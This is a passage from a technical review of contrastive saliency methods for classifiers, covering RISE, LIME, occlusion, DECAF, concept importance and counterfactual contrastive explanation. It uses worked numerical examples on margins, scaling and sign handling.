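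Centring also gives irrelevant regions a value of zero. Without it, their value tends towards the mean score as the number of masks grows. Sakowicz (2022), in *Detailed saliency maps generation using model-agnostic methods*, divided a photograph into one cell with a dog, one with a cat and one with neither. As he showed more of the image, the empty cell's value for "dog" moved closer to the dog cell's. He calls this saliency misattribution and expects it to diminish with more masks, but more masks reduce only the random part of the error.

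A real network may also favour some classes even when the whole image is hidden. If this preference adds 2 to Q's logit in every run, every RISE value for Q rises by 2, and centring removes the increase.

### Subtracting one class's map from another's

A region's effect on the margin is its effect on P's logit minus its effect on Q's, so an occlusion map of the margin is P's map minus Q's map. The same is true of RISE, because it takes a mean, and the mean of a difference is the difference of the means (linearity). In the table above, region b has centred values of +0.5 for P and −0.25 for Q, so its value for the margin is 0.5 − (−0.25) = 0.75.

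The equality holds exactly for any number of masks if both maps come from the same masks. If they come from different masks, it holds only on average, and the random errors of the two maps add up in the difference.

The equality no longer holds if each map is scaled separately before subtracting. Many programs stretch every map to run from 0 to 1 so that it fills the colour scale. For the three regions, this turns P's values into 1, 0.5 and 0, and Q's into 0.75, 0 and 1. The differences are then 0.25, 0.5 and −1, which makes c look twice as important as b, although their effects on the margin are equally large.

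Scaling each map before subtracting can also change the sign of a region's score. Suppose the largest effect of any region is 8 on P's logit and 1 on Q's, and one region adds 4 to P's logit and 1 to Q's. That region favours P by 3. After each map is divided by its largest value, the region gets 0.5 for P and 1 for Q, so it appears to favour Q. Subtracting first and scaling the result afterwards avoids this.

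The masks also have to be weighted by the right score. Petsiuk and colleagues use probabilities, and subtracting two such maps gives a map of the difference between the probabilities, not of the margin. When a classifier returns only probabilities, the user can still obtain the margin by computing log p(P) − log p(Q) for each run. This has to happen before the averaging, because taking logarithms of the averaged probabilities gives a different result.

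Prediction difference analysis does not have this property, because its score is the log-odds of one class against all the others, and the difference between two such scores is not the margin. In the three-region example, the log-odds are about 0.87 for P and −1.05 for Q, a difference of 1.92, but the margin is 1. The method could explain the margin if it used the margin itself as its score.

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin published in 2016, has the property only in a simplified form. It divides the image into superpixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels, and replaces random combinations of them with a default value such as grey. It then fits a linear model to the scores:

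score ≈ b(0) + sum of b(i) over the visible superpixels i

A superpixel supports the class if its coefficient b(i) is positive and counts against the class if b(i) is negative. Refitting the model to another class's scores gives a signed map for that class without running the classifier again.

According to Covert and colleagues, several other methods are special cases of this fit. If the fit considers only the full image and the images with one region missing, the coefficients equal the effects measured by occlusion. If it gives equal weight to every combination, the coefficients equal the differences V − H.

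But LIME usually adds a penalty on large coefficients, which leaves only a few nonzero and makes the map easier to read. The map of the margin is then generally no longer the difference of the class maps. Suppose the penalty moves each coefficient towards zero by 0.6, stopping at zero. In the example, the coefficients become 1.4, 0.4 and 0 for P, and 0.4, 0 and 0.9 for Q, so b's evidence against Q disappears. Subtracting gives 1.0, 0.4 and −0.9, with a as the main reason for preferring P. Fitting the margin directly gives 0.4, 0.9 and −0.9, with b as the main reason. It is therefore better to fit the margin directly when using LIME for a contrast.

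### Unlikely classes and sampling noise

Maps from random masks are least reliable for classes with a tiny probability. Suppose Q has a probability of 0.0001 with 7,990 of 8,000 masks and 0.2 with the other ten. Those ten masks then supply about 70 per cent of the total weight, so the map is mostly an average of ten random patterns. On its own colour scale, it may look as convincing as the map for P. Using logits reduces this problem because a few runs with an unusually high probability do not dominate the mean logit in the same way.

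Random error also affects likely classes. Brunke, Agrawal and George (2021), in *Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency Map Comparison*, ran RISE three times on each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs. They used 32,768 masks per run, four times as many as Petsiuk and colleagues used for the same type of network. The three maps agreed closely enough to count as converged for only 389 photographs.

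That figure depends heavily on the threshold. Brunke and colleagues set it at the most common distance between maps, so a large share of the photographs was bound to exceed it. Sakowicz repeated RISE three times on 50,000 ImageNet photographs with the original numbers of masks, and reports an average similarity of more than 0.999 between runs, where 1 means identical. He used an index that compares the structure of two images, and his results are hard to reconcile with those of Brunke and colleagues without a common measure. Neither study measured how often the sign of a region changes between runs, which would be more useful to know for a contrastive map.

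Part of the noise arises because RISE's formula divides by the expected number of times a pixel is visible rather than the actual number. With 8,000 masks, the expected number is 4,000, but the actual number typically differs by up to about 45, or 1.1 per cent. The map would therefore vary from pixel to pixel even if every run gave the same score. Subtracting the mean score from each run's score before weighting the masks removes this error.

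The error is largest when the score is high in nearly every run. One of the photographs on which RISE failed to converge shows several goldfish, and Brunke and colleagues suggest that almost every mask left at least one fish visible, which kept the score high. The maps converged when the researchers showed only 10 per cent of the image at a time. Centring might also have helped, but they did not try it.

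### Mask size and visible share

Smaller mask cells can show finer detail than large ones, but they need more runs to give equally stable maps. Sakowicz found that grids of more than 12 by 12 cells gave noisy maps unless he used over 10,000 masks.

Where the cell edges fall can also change the map. On another goldfish photograph, Sakowicz drew the cells by hand so that each fish had its own. When he added a cell whose edge cut through the most important fish, a different fish became the most important on the map. RISE reduces this effect by shifting each mask at random, but a feature much larger than a cell will still rarely be visible as a whole.

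The visible share has a less obvious effect when the score is a softmax probability. Sakowicz mapped a photograph of a bull mastiff with a high visible share, and the dog's eyes and snout appeared as the least important part. He found that these features also raised the scores of two other short-faced breeds, Shih-Tzu and pug. When most of the dog is already visible, showing the face may help the rival breeds more than the bull mastiff. Sakowicz concludes that the face is still necessary for recognising the breed. The map is more or less right about the probability, but a user could easily take it to mean that the face does not support "bull mastiff" at all. Separate maps of the logits would show whether it does.

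He recommends showing between 20 and 50 per cent of the image, based on tests on maps for the correct class. The best share for an alternative class could be different.

The replacement value also changes the maps. For a photograph of a bird, Brunke and colleagues found that the map highlighted the left wing with one replacement value and the feet with another. Blurring keeps some information about the hidden part, particularly about large shapes, so Covert and colleagues argue that it does not fully remove a feature. Masked images also look unlike anything in the training data, which raises doubts about any conclusion drawn from them.

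### Regions that work together

In the three-region example, each region adds the same amount to a logit whatever else is visible, which is rarely true of real networks. Suppose a network can recognise a bird from either wing, so the class's logit is 2 if at least one wing is visible and 0 if both are hidden. Hiding one wing at a time doesn't change the logit, so occlusion gives both wings a score of 0. If the logit is instead 2 only when both wings are visible and 0 otherwise, hiding either wing lowers it by 2, so occlusion gives each wing a score of 2.

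RISE handles the first case better. If each wing is visible half the time, the mean logit is 2 when a given wing is visible and 1 when it is hidden, so V − H is 1 for each wing. In the second case the means are 1 and 0, so V − H is again 1. The two RISE maps are the same after centring, although the networks work differently. Comparing the RISE maps with the occlusion maps would reveal the difference.

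Covert and colleagues favour a third summary, the Shapley value, which averages a region's effect over all the orders in which the regions could be added to an empty image. The regions' values add up to the difference between the scores of the full image and the fully hidden one. For the margin, they would show how much each region contributed to the model's preference for P. But calculating them exactly requires scoring every combination of regions, and a 7-by-7 grid has more than 500 trillion combinations. The Shapley value would not distinguish the two kinds of network either, because each wing again gets 1 in both.

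### Contrastive erasure in language models

The same subtraction works for text. A language model predicts the next token (a word or part of one) by scoring tens of thousands of possible tokens. Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, argue that ordinary saliency maps combine too many reasons for the model's choice. When GPT-2 continues "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking", a standard gradient-based map mostly highlights "from". That word explains why the next word ends in "-ing", but not why the model chose "barking" over "crying".

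Their contrastive input erasure removes one token at a time by replacing the numbers that represent it with zeros. With P as the token that the model predicted, Q as the alternative, and q for the model's output for a token, the value of input token i is

[q(P) with all tokens − q(P) without i] − [q(Q) with all tokens − q(Q) without i]

If q is the logit, this is the effect of token i on the margin, as in occlusion. An input of 20 tokens needs 21 runs, and the same runs work for every alternative. In Yin and Neubig's example, the contrastive map for "barking" instead of "crying" highlights "dog", and the one for "barking" instead of "walking" highlights "stop".

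"Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations" tested erasure and two gradient-based methods on pairs of sentences that differ in one word, where only one sentence is grammatical. In "Many teenagers were helping themselves", the word "teenagers" is the reason "themselves" is right and "herself" is wrong. The paper used rules to find such words automatically and checked how highly each map ranked them. For both GPT-2 and the somewhat larger GPT-Neo, contrastive maps generally ranked them higher than ordinary maps did. Ordinary maps did not always do better than random numbers. For most methods, the advantage of contrastive maps grew with the distance between the decisive word and the prediction.

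These results show that contrastive maps agree better with grammar, but they do not prove that the maps describe the model correctly, since a model could produce the right pronoun for some other reason. Yin and Neubig report that contrastive maps made people significantly better at guessing which of two words GPT-2 gave a higher probability. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) later compared its own contrastive methods with the same erasure formula on a smaller version of GPT-2.

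A positive value does not require that erasing a token make the alternative more likely and the predicted token less likely, although both papers describe the formula as measuring how far erasure does both. In the three-region example, removing a lowers P's logit by 2 and Q's by 1, so a's effect on the margin is +1. A region that added 0.5 to P's logit and subtracted 0.5 from Q's would also have an effect of +1. A map of the margin gives these two regions the same colour, even though the first supports both classes and the second supports P and counts against Q.

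## Separating increases from decreases and combining them in one map

A margin map gives each region a single number that combines its effects on two classes. With random masks, that number also combines the region's effects in many surroundings. Separating increases from decreases recovers some of the information lost by combining these effects.

### Positive and negative parts

Any effect u has a positive part and a negative part:

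pos(u) = max(u, 0) and neg(u) = max(−u, 0)

At least one of pos(u) and neg(u) is always zero. The effect is pos(u) − neg(u), and its size is pos(u) + neg(u). The split is useful when a program measures the same region many times, hiding different parts of the image each time, and averages the positive and negative parts separately. For a single measurement, the split adds no information to the signed effect.

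Suppose a patch of water raises a score by 0.4 when the bird's legs are visible and lowers it by 0.4 when they are hidden, and the legs are visible in half of the masks. The positive and negative parts each average 0.2. Their difference, the signed mean, is 0, while their sum, the mean magnitude, is 0.4. A map of the signed mean would leave the water blank, as if it had no effect on the score.

RISE cannot provide the two averages because it never measures a region's effect under one particular mask. That requires running the model twice with the same mask, once with the region visible and once with it hidden. On a 7 by 7 grid, each mask takes 50 runs, one for the mask itself and one with each of the 49 cells switched. A hundred masks take 5,000 runs, which is within the range RISE normally uses, but this gives only 100 measurements per cell.

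*Towards Visual Saliency Explanations of Face Verification* (Lu, Xu and Ebrahimi, 2023) uses CorrRISE, a method that needs less computation and separates positive from negative values only after averaging. It explains why a face recognition system classifies two photographs as the same person or different people. The program applies 500 masks, each hiding random patches of one face, and records the system's similarity score between the masked face and the other face each time. For each pixel, it calculates the correlation between the pixel's visibility and the similarity score. Pixels with a positive correlation go on a map of similar regions and those with a negative correlation go on a map of dissimilar regions, so no pixel can appear on both. The patch of water would appear on neither, since its correlation with the score would be about zero.

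Another drawback of correlation is that subtracting Q's correlation map from P's does not give a map of the margin. For a region that is either fully visible or fully hidden, the correlation is V − H, the centred RISE effect from the previous section, multiplied by a constant and divided by the standard deviation of the scores. The sign is right, but the standard deviation differs between classes, so the two maps are scaled differently.

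The order of steps matters for the margin too. A program should subtract the effect on Q from the effect on P under each mask before splitting the result into positive and negative parts. Splitting first and subtracting only the positive parts would leave out region b's negative effect on Q. Subtracting standard Grad-CAM maps has the same problem.

Averaging the parts separately prevents small accidental effects from cancelling. Suppose a region has no real influence on the score, but the edges of the masks cause normally distributed effects with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.1. As the number of masks grows, the signed mean approaches 0, but the mean of each part approaches 0.04 and the mean magnitude approaches 0.08. A faint region that appears equally on both maps may therefore be only noise.

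### Signs that change between runs

An effect that changes sign from mask to mask is different from an estimate that changes sign between runs of the whole procedure. *SLICE* (Bora and Terhörst, 2024) identifies sign changes between runs as one of two main inconsistencies in LIME, along with changes in superpixel ranking. An example in the supplementary material (Bora, 2024) shows superpixels that supported "Egyptian cat" in one run of LIME and counted against it in another.

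SLICE removes superpixels with unstable signs before it computes the final explanation. *Reproducibility Study of 'SLICE'* repeated the experiments on three image collections and confirmed that the results are more consistent than LIME's. Removing these superpixels makes the map more dependable, but it could also discard regions that matter. The patch of water changes the score by 0.4 under every mask, but its average effect is zero, so its estimated sign would be close to random in every run. Separate averages for increases and decreases would show both effects, and a user could then check which other region determines the sign.

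### Rules for combining the parts

The table compares four ways to combine the two averages into one number. The weighted mix gives the positive part a weight of 0.75 and the negative part 0.25.

| Region's effects | pos | neg | Signed sum | Sum of magnitudes | Weighted mix | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always +0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | +0.4 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0 |
| +0.4 or −0.4, equally often | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
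| Always −0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | −0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 |
| +0.4 in one mask out of ten, otherwise 0 | 0.04 | 0 | +0.04 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0 |

The signed sum, pos − neg, shows whether a region raises or lowers the score on average. It is the right choice for most contrastive maps because it keeps the direction of the effect, and its values for P and Q can be subtracted. But it is zero both for a region the model ignores and for one whose effects cancel.

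The sum of magnitudes, pos + neg, measures how strongly a region affects the model in either direction. The first three regions in the table all get 0.4, so a user who asked what supports spoonbill might see the strongest evidence against it. *A matter of attitude* (2023) makes the same objection to gradient maps that use absolute values.

A weighted mix suits a user who wants to see both kinds of region on one map but cares more about one of them. Wang and colleagues' counterfactual contrastive explanation (CCE) uses such a mix. The viewer cannot recover the parts from the mixed value. For example, a value of 0.1 could come from a steady effect of −0.4 or from a positive part of about 0.13 with no negative part. The weights are also a matter of choice, and changing them can change which region ranks highest.

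The product of the positive and negative parts is above zero only where both parts are. It picks out regions that can push the score either way and leaves out those that steadily support or steadily oppose the class. A product can also combine maps for different classes, as in the gradient-based method SCOUT. For example, multiplying the positive part for P by the negative part for Q picks out regions that raise the score for P and lower the score for Q. A region that strongly supports P but has no effect on Q would get zero, although it may be the main reason P scores higher than Q.

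A two-colour display shows both the positive and negative parts, so the researcher can postpone the choice. This works well when each region has only one part. If a region has both, a single coloured pixel can show only their difference, so the researcher needs two panels or a colour scale with two dimensions. Even two panels do not show how often an effect occurred, because an effect of +0.8 under half of the masks and 0 under the rest averages to the same positive part as +0.4 under every mask.

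### Colour scales for signed maps

Scaling each map separately also removes the difference in strength between the positive and negative parts when they are on separate maps. Suppose the largest positive part of any region is 0.4 and the largest negative part is 0.04. After separate scaling, both become 1 and get the deepest colour. A positive part of 0.1 becomes 0.25 and a negative part of 0.03 becomes 0.75, so the weaker effect looks three times as strong as the stronger one. Dividing both maps by 0.4 preserves their relative strengths.

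Captum offers both separate and shared scales. Its "positive" and "negative" views are each scaled to their own values, so placing them side by side produces this distortion. The "all" view shows both signs on one scale from red through white to green. By default, though, Captum displays absolute values in blue, so users don't see the signs unless they change the setting.

A single scale can also mislead if its neutral colour is not at zero. *Visualizing Results*, from the documentation of Zennit, another explanation package, illustrates this with values from −0.5 to 1.0 on a scale from blue through white to red. The default setting assigns the lowest value to full blue and the highest to full red, which puts white at +0.25, so an effect of +0.2 appears blue, as if it were negative. For signed maps, the documentation recommends a symmetric setting, which here runs from −1.0 to 1.0 and makes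 the intensities of red and blue comparable.

Another option is to scale the maps separately and then restore some of the difference between them. *Explanation of Face Recognition via Saliency Maps* (Lu and Ebrahimi, 2023) compares a photograph with one of the same person and one of a different person. It scales the map for each pair, then reweights the maps by the difference in similarity between the pairs. The map for the different person comes out paler, which correctly indicates a worse match. But the reweighting depends on the overall similarity scores, not on the regions' effects, so a viewer still cannot compare regions across the two maps in the same units.

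### Effects on P and on Q

The margin also combines effects on two classes. A region can raise, lower or leave unchanged each of the two logits. The following are the possible combinations, excluding regions that affect neither logit.

| Effect on P's logit | Effect on Q's logit | Kind of effect | Effect on the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| + | + | Shared, supports both | Depends on which is larger |
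| − | − | Shared, counts against both | Depends on which is larger |
| + | 0 | One-sided, supports P | + |
| 0 | − | One-sided, counts against Q | + |
| − | 0 | One-sided, counts against P | − |
| 0 | + | One-sided, supports Q | − |
| + | − | Opposed, favours P | + |
| − | + | Opposed, favours Q | − |

In the three-region example, a is shared, b is opposed and c is one-sided. The flamingo's body is shared and its neck is opposed. Its bill adds 1.0 to the spoonbill logit but subtracts only 0.2 from the flamingo logit, so it is one-sided if the researcher treats an effect of 0.2 as zero and opposed otherwise.

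Sorting the effects into these kinds gives information that the margin alone does not. If most effects are shared and nearly cancel, the model uses much the same features for both classes and has little to tell them apart. If most are one-sided, the model may be using good evidence for P but none against Q.

The table works for logits but not for softmax probabilities, where the one-sided region c would look opposed. With only two classes, every effect on the probabilities would look opposed.

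Logits bring back the problem of shared terms, however. If region c also added 3 to every class's logit, it would count as shared, although the addition would not change the probabilities. Subtracting a region's average effect over all classes removes the shared term, but zero then means the region's average effect instead of no effect. Region a has effects of 2, 1 and 0 on P, Q and R, with an average of 1, so the subtraction changes it from shared to one-sided. The sign of the effect on the margin is the same in every version. A region's kind can depend on which zero is used, so a researcher should state the choice.

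*A matter of attitude* points out that raising a pixel's value can increase the true class's score and still make the prediction worse, if a wrong class's score increases more. It therefore proposes maps of "active" pixels, where the gradient for the predicted class is higher than for any other class considered, and of "inactive" pixels, where it is the lowest. These maps compare all the classes at once, but they do not show which other class a pixel would help.

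### Contrastive concept importance

Visser, Roberts and Hammer (2026), in *Contrastive Concept Importance*, sort effects in this way for concepts instead of regions. A concept here is a recurring pattern in a network's internal activations, which ideally corresponds to something a person can name, such as the shape of an ear. Their method has four steps:

1. Collect the activations of a late layer for images of P, and find ten concepts whose combinations, in varying amounts, approximately reproduce them.
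2. Work out how much of each concept a new image contains.
3. Apply integrated gradients to the margin, starting from an image representation with no concepts, to get each concept's contribution.
4. Split this contribution into support for P's logit and suppression of Q's logit, which add up to the contribution to the margin.

If only a linear layer separates the concepts from the logits, the contribution in step 3 equals the effect of removing the concept from the approximated activations. The method then gives the same result as a perturbation method that hides concepts instead of patches. Suppression in step 4 is the effect on Q's logit with its sign reversed, so a shared concept has one positive and one negative component.

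Visser and colleagues used a ResNet50 network trained on ImageNet, which often confuses beagles with English foxhounds. One concept was very important for "beagle" but much less so for the choice between the two breeds. Another favoured foxhound, although it came from images of beagles. Several important concepts strongly supported both breeds, so their effects partly cancelled in the margin between the two class scores. When Visser and colleagues replaced foxhound with Rhodesian ridgeback, which the network confuses with beagle less often, more of the concepts supported beagle and had little effect on ridgeback. This difference could explain why the first pair is harder to tell apart, but the comparison covers only two pairs.

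To test the rankings more widely, they removed the top two concepts from the network's activations for 202 pairs of classes. Removing concepts chosen by the contrastive ranking moved the margin in the expected direction more than removing those chosen at random or by ordinary importance for the predicted class. The advantage over ordinary importance was largest for concepts that favoured Q. Ordinary importance is a fairly weak baseline here, because it has no signs and ignores Q, while the contrastive ranking is derived from the same margin that the test measures. The test does show that the signs still hold when the activations are actually changed.

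In their other test, Visser and colleagues used the WordNet hierarchy to measure class similarity. For each of 12 target classes, they chose progressively less similar alternatives and removed the top two contrastive concepts each time. They then compared the change in the margin with the change in a broader contrast, such as dogs against everything else. When the classes were similar, removing the concepts also changed the broader contrast a good deal. As the alternatives became less similar, the change became more specific to the margin, and this was consistent across the targets. They report no such test for concepts chosen by ordinary importance, so the pattern may partly reflect how the network organises its classes.

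Visser and colleagues also average contributions over many images, both with their signs and as absolute values. The signed average has the same problem as averaging over masks, because a concept that favours beagle in half of the photographs and foxhound in the other half can have a mean of zero. They advise caution about the exact sizes of the contributions, since the ten concepts only approximate the activations. The concepts also come from images of P alone, so a feature found only in Q may not be among them.

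### Paired reveal in DECAF

The preprint *DECAF* (Decomposition of Evidence, Contradiction, And Fragility; You, 2026) separates responses by comparing them with a final effect instead of with zero. It starts with a factual–counterfactual pair, two inputs that differ in one factor, such as the same bird photographed against water and against grass. It then tracks how the model's response to that factor develops as both inputs become visible.

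The procedure, called paired reveal, starts both inputs from the same uninformative state, such as a heavily blurred image. It then reveals them step by step, always to the same degree, and runs the model on both at each stage. Let q be the score, x⁺(t) and x⁻(t) the two inputs at stage t, and t = 1 the stage at which both are fully visible. The response at stage t and the final effect are

r(t) = q(x⁺(t)) − q(x⁻(t)) and d = r(1)

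The researcher also chooses a threshold ε for the smallest final effect that counts. DECAF assigns the size of each response, |r(t)|, to one of three components:

- Evidence, if |d| is at least ε and r(t) has the same sign as d
- Contradiction, if |d| is at least ε and r(t) has the opposite sign
- Fragility, if |d| is less than ε

It averages each component over the stages to give E, C and F, which add up to the mean magnitude of the response. The table shows three invented pairs with a threshold of 0.02 and equal weight for each stage.

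| Responses at 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 per cent revealed | E | C | F | Mean magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, −0.2, 0.1, 0.3, 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 0, 0.3, 0.4, 0.29, 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0, 0.3, 0.4, 0.29, 0.02 | 0.202 | 0 | 0 | 0.202 |

The first two pairs have the same mean magnitude, but the factor affects the model's final output only in the first. The second and third are almost identical, yet a difference of 0.01 in the final effect changes the label of the whole response from fragility to evidence. You proves that changing the threshold has a limited effect on the averages if few pairs have final effects between the old and new values. The label of any single pair close to the threshold is still rather arbitrary.

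In DECAF, responses that lower the score count as evidence when the final effect is negative, so evidence is not the same as support for a class. Swapping the two inputs leaves E, C and F unchanged, so a researcher would also have to record the sign of d to draw a signed map.

You proves that the assignment is the only one that meets three conditions. First, the components must add up to |r(t)|. Second, fragility must be zero when the final effect reaches the threshold, and evidence and contradiction must be zero when it does not. Third, a response in the direction of the final effect must not count as contradiction, and one in the opposite direction must not count as evidence. In each case, these conditions rule out all but one component, which must then take the whole response.

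The theorem rules out other ways of dividing the response under these conditions, but it does not justify the conditions. You states that the theorem does not establish a hard threshold as the only reasonable choice. A gradual transition from fragility to evidence would break the second condition but might still be more sensible for pairs near the threshold.

Contradiction is useful because it distinguishes an effect that disappears from one that reverses. Suppose a factor has an effect of 0.4 in 70 per cent of cases. If its effect is zero in the other 30 per cent, E is 0.28 and C is 0. If its effect in those cases is −0.4, E is still 0.28 but C is 0.12, and the mean magnitude is 0.4, the same as if the effect had never changed.

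### Controlled tests of DECAF

The first test of the components used 3D Shapes, a set of rendered scenes in which a researcher can change one factor, such as wall colour, while keeping everything else the same. The models were a small vision transformer and ResNet-18, a convolutional network.

To test the evidence measure E, You trained models to recognise an object's shape when the wall colour usually indicated the shape. Across 52 saved versions of the models, E for wall colour minus E for shape correlated at 0.936 with the accuracy lost when the link between wall colour and label was reversed. The test of the contradiction measure C used 30 models trained on tasks in which changing the wall colour preserved, removed or reversed the effect of the object's colour. C correlated at 0.961 with how often the predicted labels swapped, compared with −0.036 for the mean magnitude.

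For the fragility test, You trained 18 models, some to react to floor colour in partly revealed images, some to ignore it there, and some with neither aim. F closely matched how often changing the floor colour in such images changed the prediction. This is a weaker test, because F and the behaviour it should predict both concern responses to partly revealed images.

A further experiment used 135 classifiers on Covertype, a table of forest data. E, C and F had rank correlations of 0.864, 0.987 and 0.974 with the corresponding behaviours, compared with 0.804, −0.207 and 0.588 for the mean magnitude. A simpler measure of opposed responses did almost as well as C and F, with correlations of 0.974 and 0.965. The data for one task were designed to make the models reverse an effect, but several types of model removed it instead, and C correctly stayed near zero for them. When used to label a model's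 behaviour, DECAF was right only 58.7 per cent of the time.

### The ImageNet-9 audit

The next test of DECAF used ImageNet-9, which groups photographs into nine broad classes and includes versions with the same foreground on a different background. The audit covered 72 models: 24 existing ImageNet classifiers and 48 networks that You fine-tuned to depend on backgrounds to different degrees. The score was the probability of the true class, the threshold was 0.02, and each pair of images took nine stages and 18 runs.

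You defined three behaviours from the models' predictions, without using E, C or F:

- Evidence: the model is right with a background from the same class, but a random background changes its prediction or lowers the true class's probability by at least 0.20.
- Contradiction: changing the background makes the model switch to the class that the new background belongs to.
- Fragility: the final effect of the background is below 0.02, but blurring, noise or another separate change alters the prediction or shifts the probability by at least 0.20.

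The main test used 32 of the models and 768 foregrounds. It made 8,289 comparisons between cases that showed different behaviours but had mean magnitudes within 5 per cent of each other. The largest of the three components corresponded 96.4 per cent of the time to a behaviour that was present, compared with 35.0 per cent for magnitude alone.

The gap is less impressive than it looks. A single magnitude gives no basis for choosing among the three behaviours, so 35.0 per cent is about what guessing would achieve. Some of the agreement is also built in, because the definitions overlap with the method. A case can count as fragile only if the final effect is below 0.02, the same threshold below which DECAF sets evidence to zero. A drop of 0.20 in probability is far above that threshold, so that pair cannot count as fragile. In a separate comparison within narrow bands of magnitude, the average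 AUROC rose from 0.517 to 0.677. AUROC is the chance that a case with the behaviour scores higher than a case without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

Among pairs with a final effect below the threshold, You reports an AUROC for fragile behaviour of 0.878 for F and 0.433 for the mean magnitude. This difference is hard to interpret because F is defined as the mean magnitude for these pairs, so both should rank them identically. The figures can differ only if the calculation also included other pairs, in which case the threshold itself may account for much of F's advantage. For evidence, the size of the final effect alone did better than E (0.960 against 0.930), as You expected from the way the behaviour was defined.

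The most useful finding for perturbation methods is that the order in which an image becomes visible affects mean magnitude and fragility far more than evidence. You's study compared two ways of revealing the same pairs, gradually removing the blur and revealing the images patch by patch. Mean magnitude was about 1.8 times as high with patches as with blur removal, and fragility was more than four times as high, while evidence hardly changed. The two procedures ranked the models very differently by mean magnitude (rank correlations of 0.17 and 0.26 for two kinds of background change) but much more similarly by evidence (0.86 and 0.77). Much of a model's response to masking may therefore depend on how the researcher masks the image. As You notes, fragility could result from unnatural-looking images or from a model that is close to changing its prediction, and the measure does not show which.

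### From pairs to contrastive maps

DECAF can also produce a saliency map if one input is the original photograph and the other is a copy with one region replaced. The program repeats this for each region and uses E as the region's value. For 16 regions and nine stages, this takes 153 runs, because all the regions share the runs on the original photograph.

You compared these maps with the measured effects of changing each region. On ImageNet, the rank correlation was 0.379 for DECAF with nine stages, 0.371 for the final effect alone and 0.179 for RISE with only 512 masks. The intermediate stages added almost nothing to ordinary occlusion when the test removed patches the same way DECAF does. On FunnyBirds, a collection of artificial birds with replaceable parts, the test changed parts differently from DECAF, and the stages raised the correlation from 0.324 to 0.406. Most of this gain came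 from a vision transformer, and the stages made the result slightly worse for the VGG16 network.

These experiments do not examine why a model preferred P to Q. DECAF accepts any single number as its score, including the margin, but You's paper does not test this extension to contrastive maps. The existing runs would be enough for any alternative class if the program stored all the logits. The threshold would need a new value because 0.02 in probability has no fixed equivalent on the margin.

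Using the margin would also change the meaning of fragility. The flamingo's pink body, for example, has no final effect on the margin. If it added 2 to the flamingo logit and 1 to the spoonbill logit when the image was half revealed, DECAF would count the difference as fragility, even if the body supported both classes at every stage. To distinguish such shared evidence from a response that really disappears, a researcher would also have to check the effect on each logit.

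## Positive and negative maps from an image altered towards the alternative class

Masking methods remove one part of the photograph and record how the scores change. Counterfactual contrastive explanation (CCE), the method behind the weighted mix in the previous section, instead makes very slight changes to the whole photograph, chosen to lower the score for P and raise the score for Q. It then compares the network's internal features before and after the changes, and draws the increases and decreases on separate maps.

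Like a perturbation method, CCE changes the input and reruns the model, but it uses gradients both to find the changes and to draw the maps. It also needs the outputs of one of the network's internal layers. Someone who can see only a model's scores could therefore use RISE but not CCE.

### The altered image

Let x be the original photograph and x′ the altered one. To answer "why P rather than Q?", Wang and colleagues search for the x′ that minimises

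z(P)² − z(Q)² + γ × mean squared change in the other logits

where z(P) and z(Q) are the logits for x′. The first term should lower P's logit, the second should raise Q's, and the third should keep the other logits where they were. For the simpler question "why P?", they leave out the second term and hold every logit except P's steady.

The distance between x and x′ may not exceed 2.0. The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values, which run from 0 to 1. Spread evenly over an image of 224 by 224 pixels, a change of this size would alter each value by about 0.005, which is little more than one step on the usual scale from 0 to 255 and too small to notice.

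The search uses projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard algorithm for making adversarial examples, which are images changed slightly to make a network misclassify them. At each step, the program moves all the pixel values slightly in the direction that reduces the formula's value. If the image has moved too far from the original, the program shrinks the change to fit the limit. CCE runs this search from five starting points and uses all five altered images.

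The third term addresses what *Robust Perturbation for Visual Explanation* (2022) calls class distortion, meaning unexpected changes in the prediction while a method perturbs the image. If the perturbation also raised the heron logit, for example, the maps would no longer be about flamingo and spoonbill alone. But the term averages over all the other classes, so a single class has little influence on it. ImageNet has 998 classes besides P and Q, and Wang and colleagues set γ to 20, so if the heron logit rose by 3, the penalty would be 20 × 9/998, or about 0.18. By comparison, raising Q's logit from 10 to 11 would reduce the formula's value by 21. The term discourages shifts across many classes, but it could easily let one similar class rise along with Q.

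### What the squares leave open

The second term, −z(Q)², has the same value whether Q's logit is −5 or +5. Its derivative with respect to z(Q) is −2z(Q), so the program raises Q's logit if it is above zero and lowers it if it is below zero. If the logit is exactly zero, this term does not move it. The first term has a similar problem, because it moves P's logit towards zero from either side.

In the three-class example with logits of 3, 2 and 0, the program would lower P's logit and raise Q's, as intended. Subtracting 4 from every logit gives −1, −2 and −4 and leaves the probabilities unchanged. But the program would now raise P's logit towards zero and lower Q's further, the opposite of what the user asked for.

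This probably does little harm when Q is the runner-up. A trained model's logits tend to average close to zero, and the second-highest of 1,000 is normally well above the average. But a user may ask about a class the model ranked low, and many of those will have negative logits. Wang and colleagues do not report how often the network assigned the altered image to Q, so it is hard to tell how much the squares matter in practice.

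Elliott, Law and Russell (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers using Adversarial Perturbations on the Perceptual Ball*, minimise a square that does fix the direction, (margin − T)². The margin is the predicted class's score minus the highest other score, and T is a negative target. If T is −2, for example, the formula is smallest when the highest-scoring other class is ahead by 2. The same formula would work for any chosen Q if it used the margin between P and Q, and a term shared by all the logits would cancel.

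### Imperceptible changes as counterfactuals

An altered image that the network assigns to spoonbill will usually still look like a flamingo. Augustin, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability*, point out that ordinary networks change their predictions in response to invisible noise, and therefore consider robustness against such noise necessary for visual counterfactuals. On a restricted version of ImageNet, attacks within a distance of 3.5 reduced an ordinary network's accuracy from 96.6 per cent to zero. CCE has a tighter limit and targets one particular class, but this result makes it plausible that many of its altered images do change the prediction.

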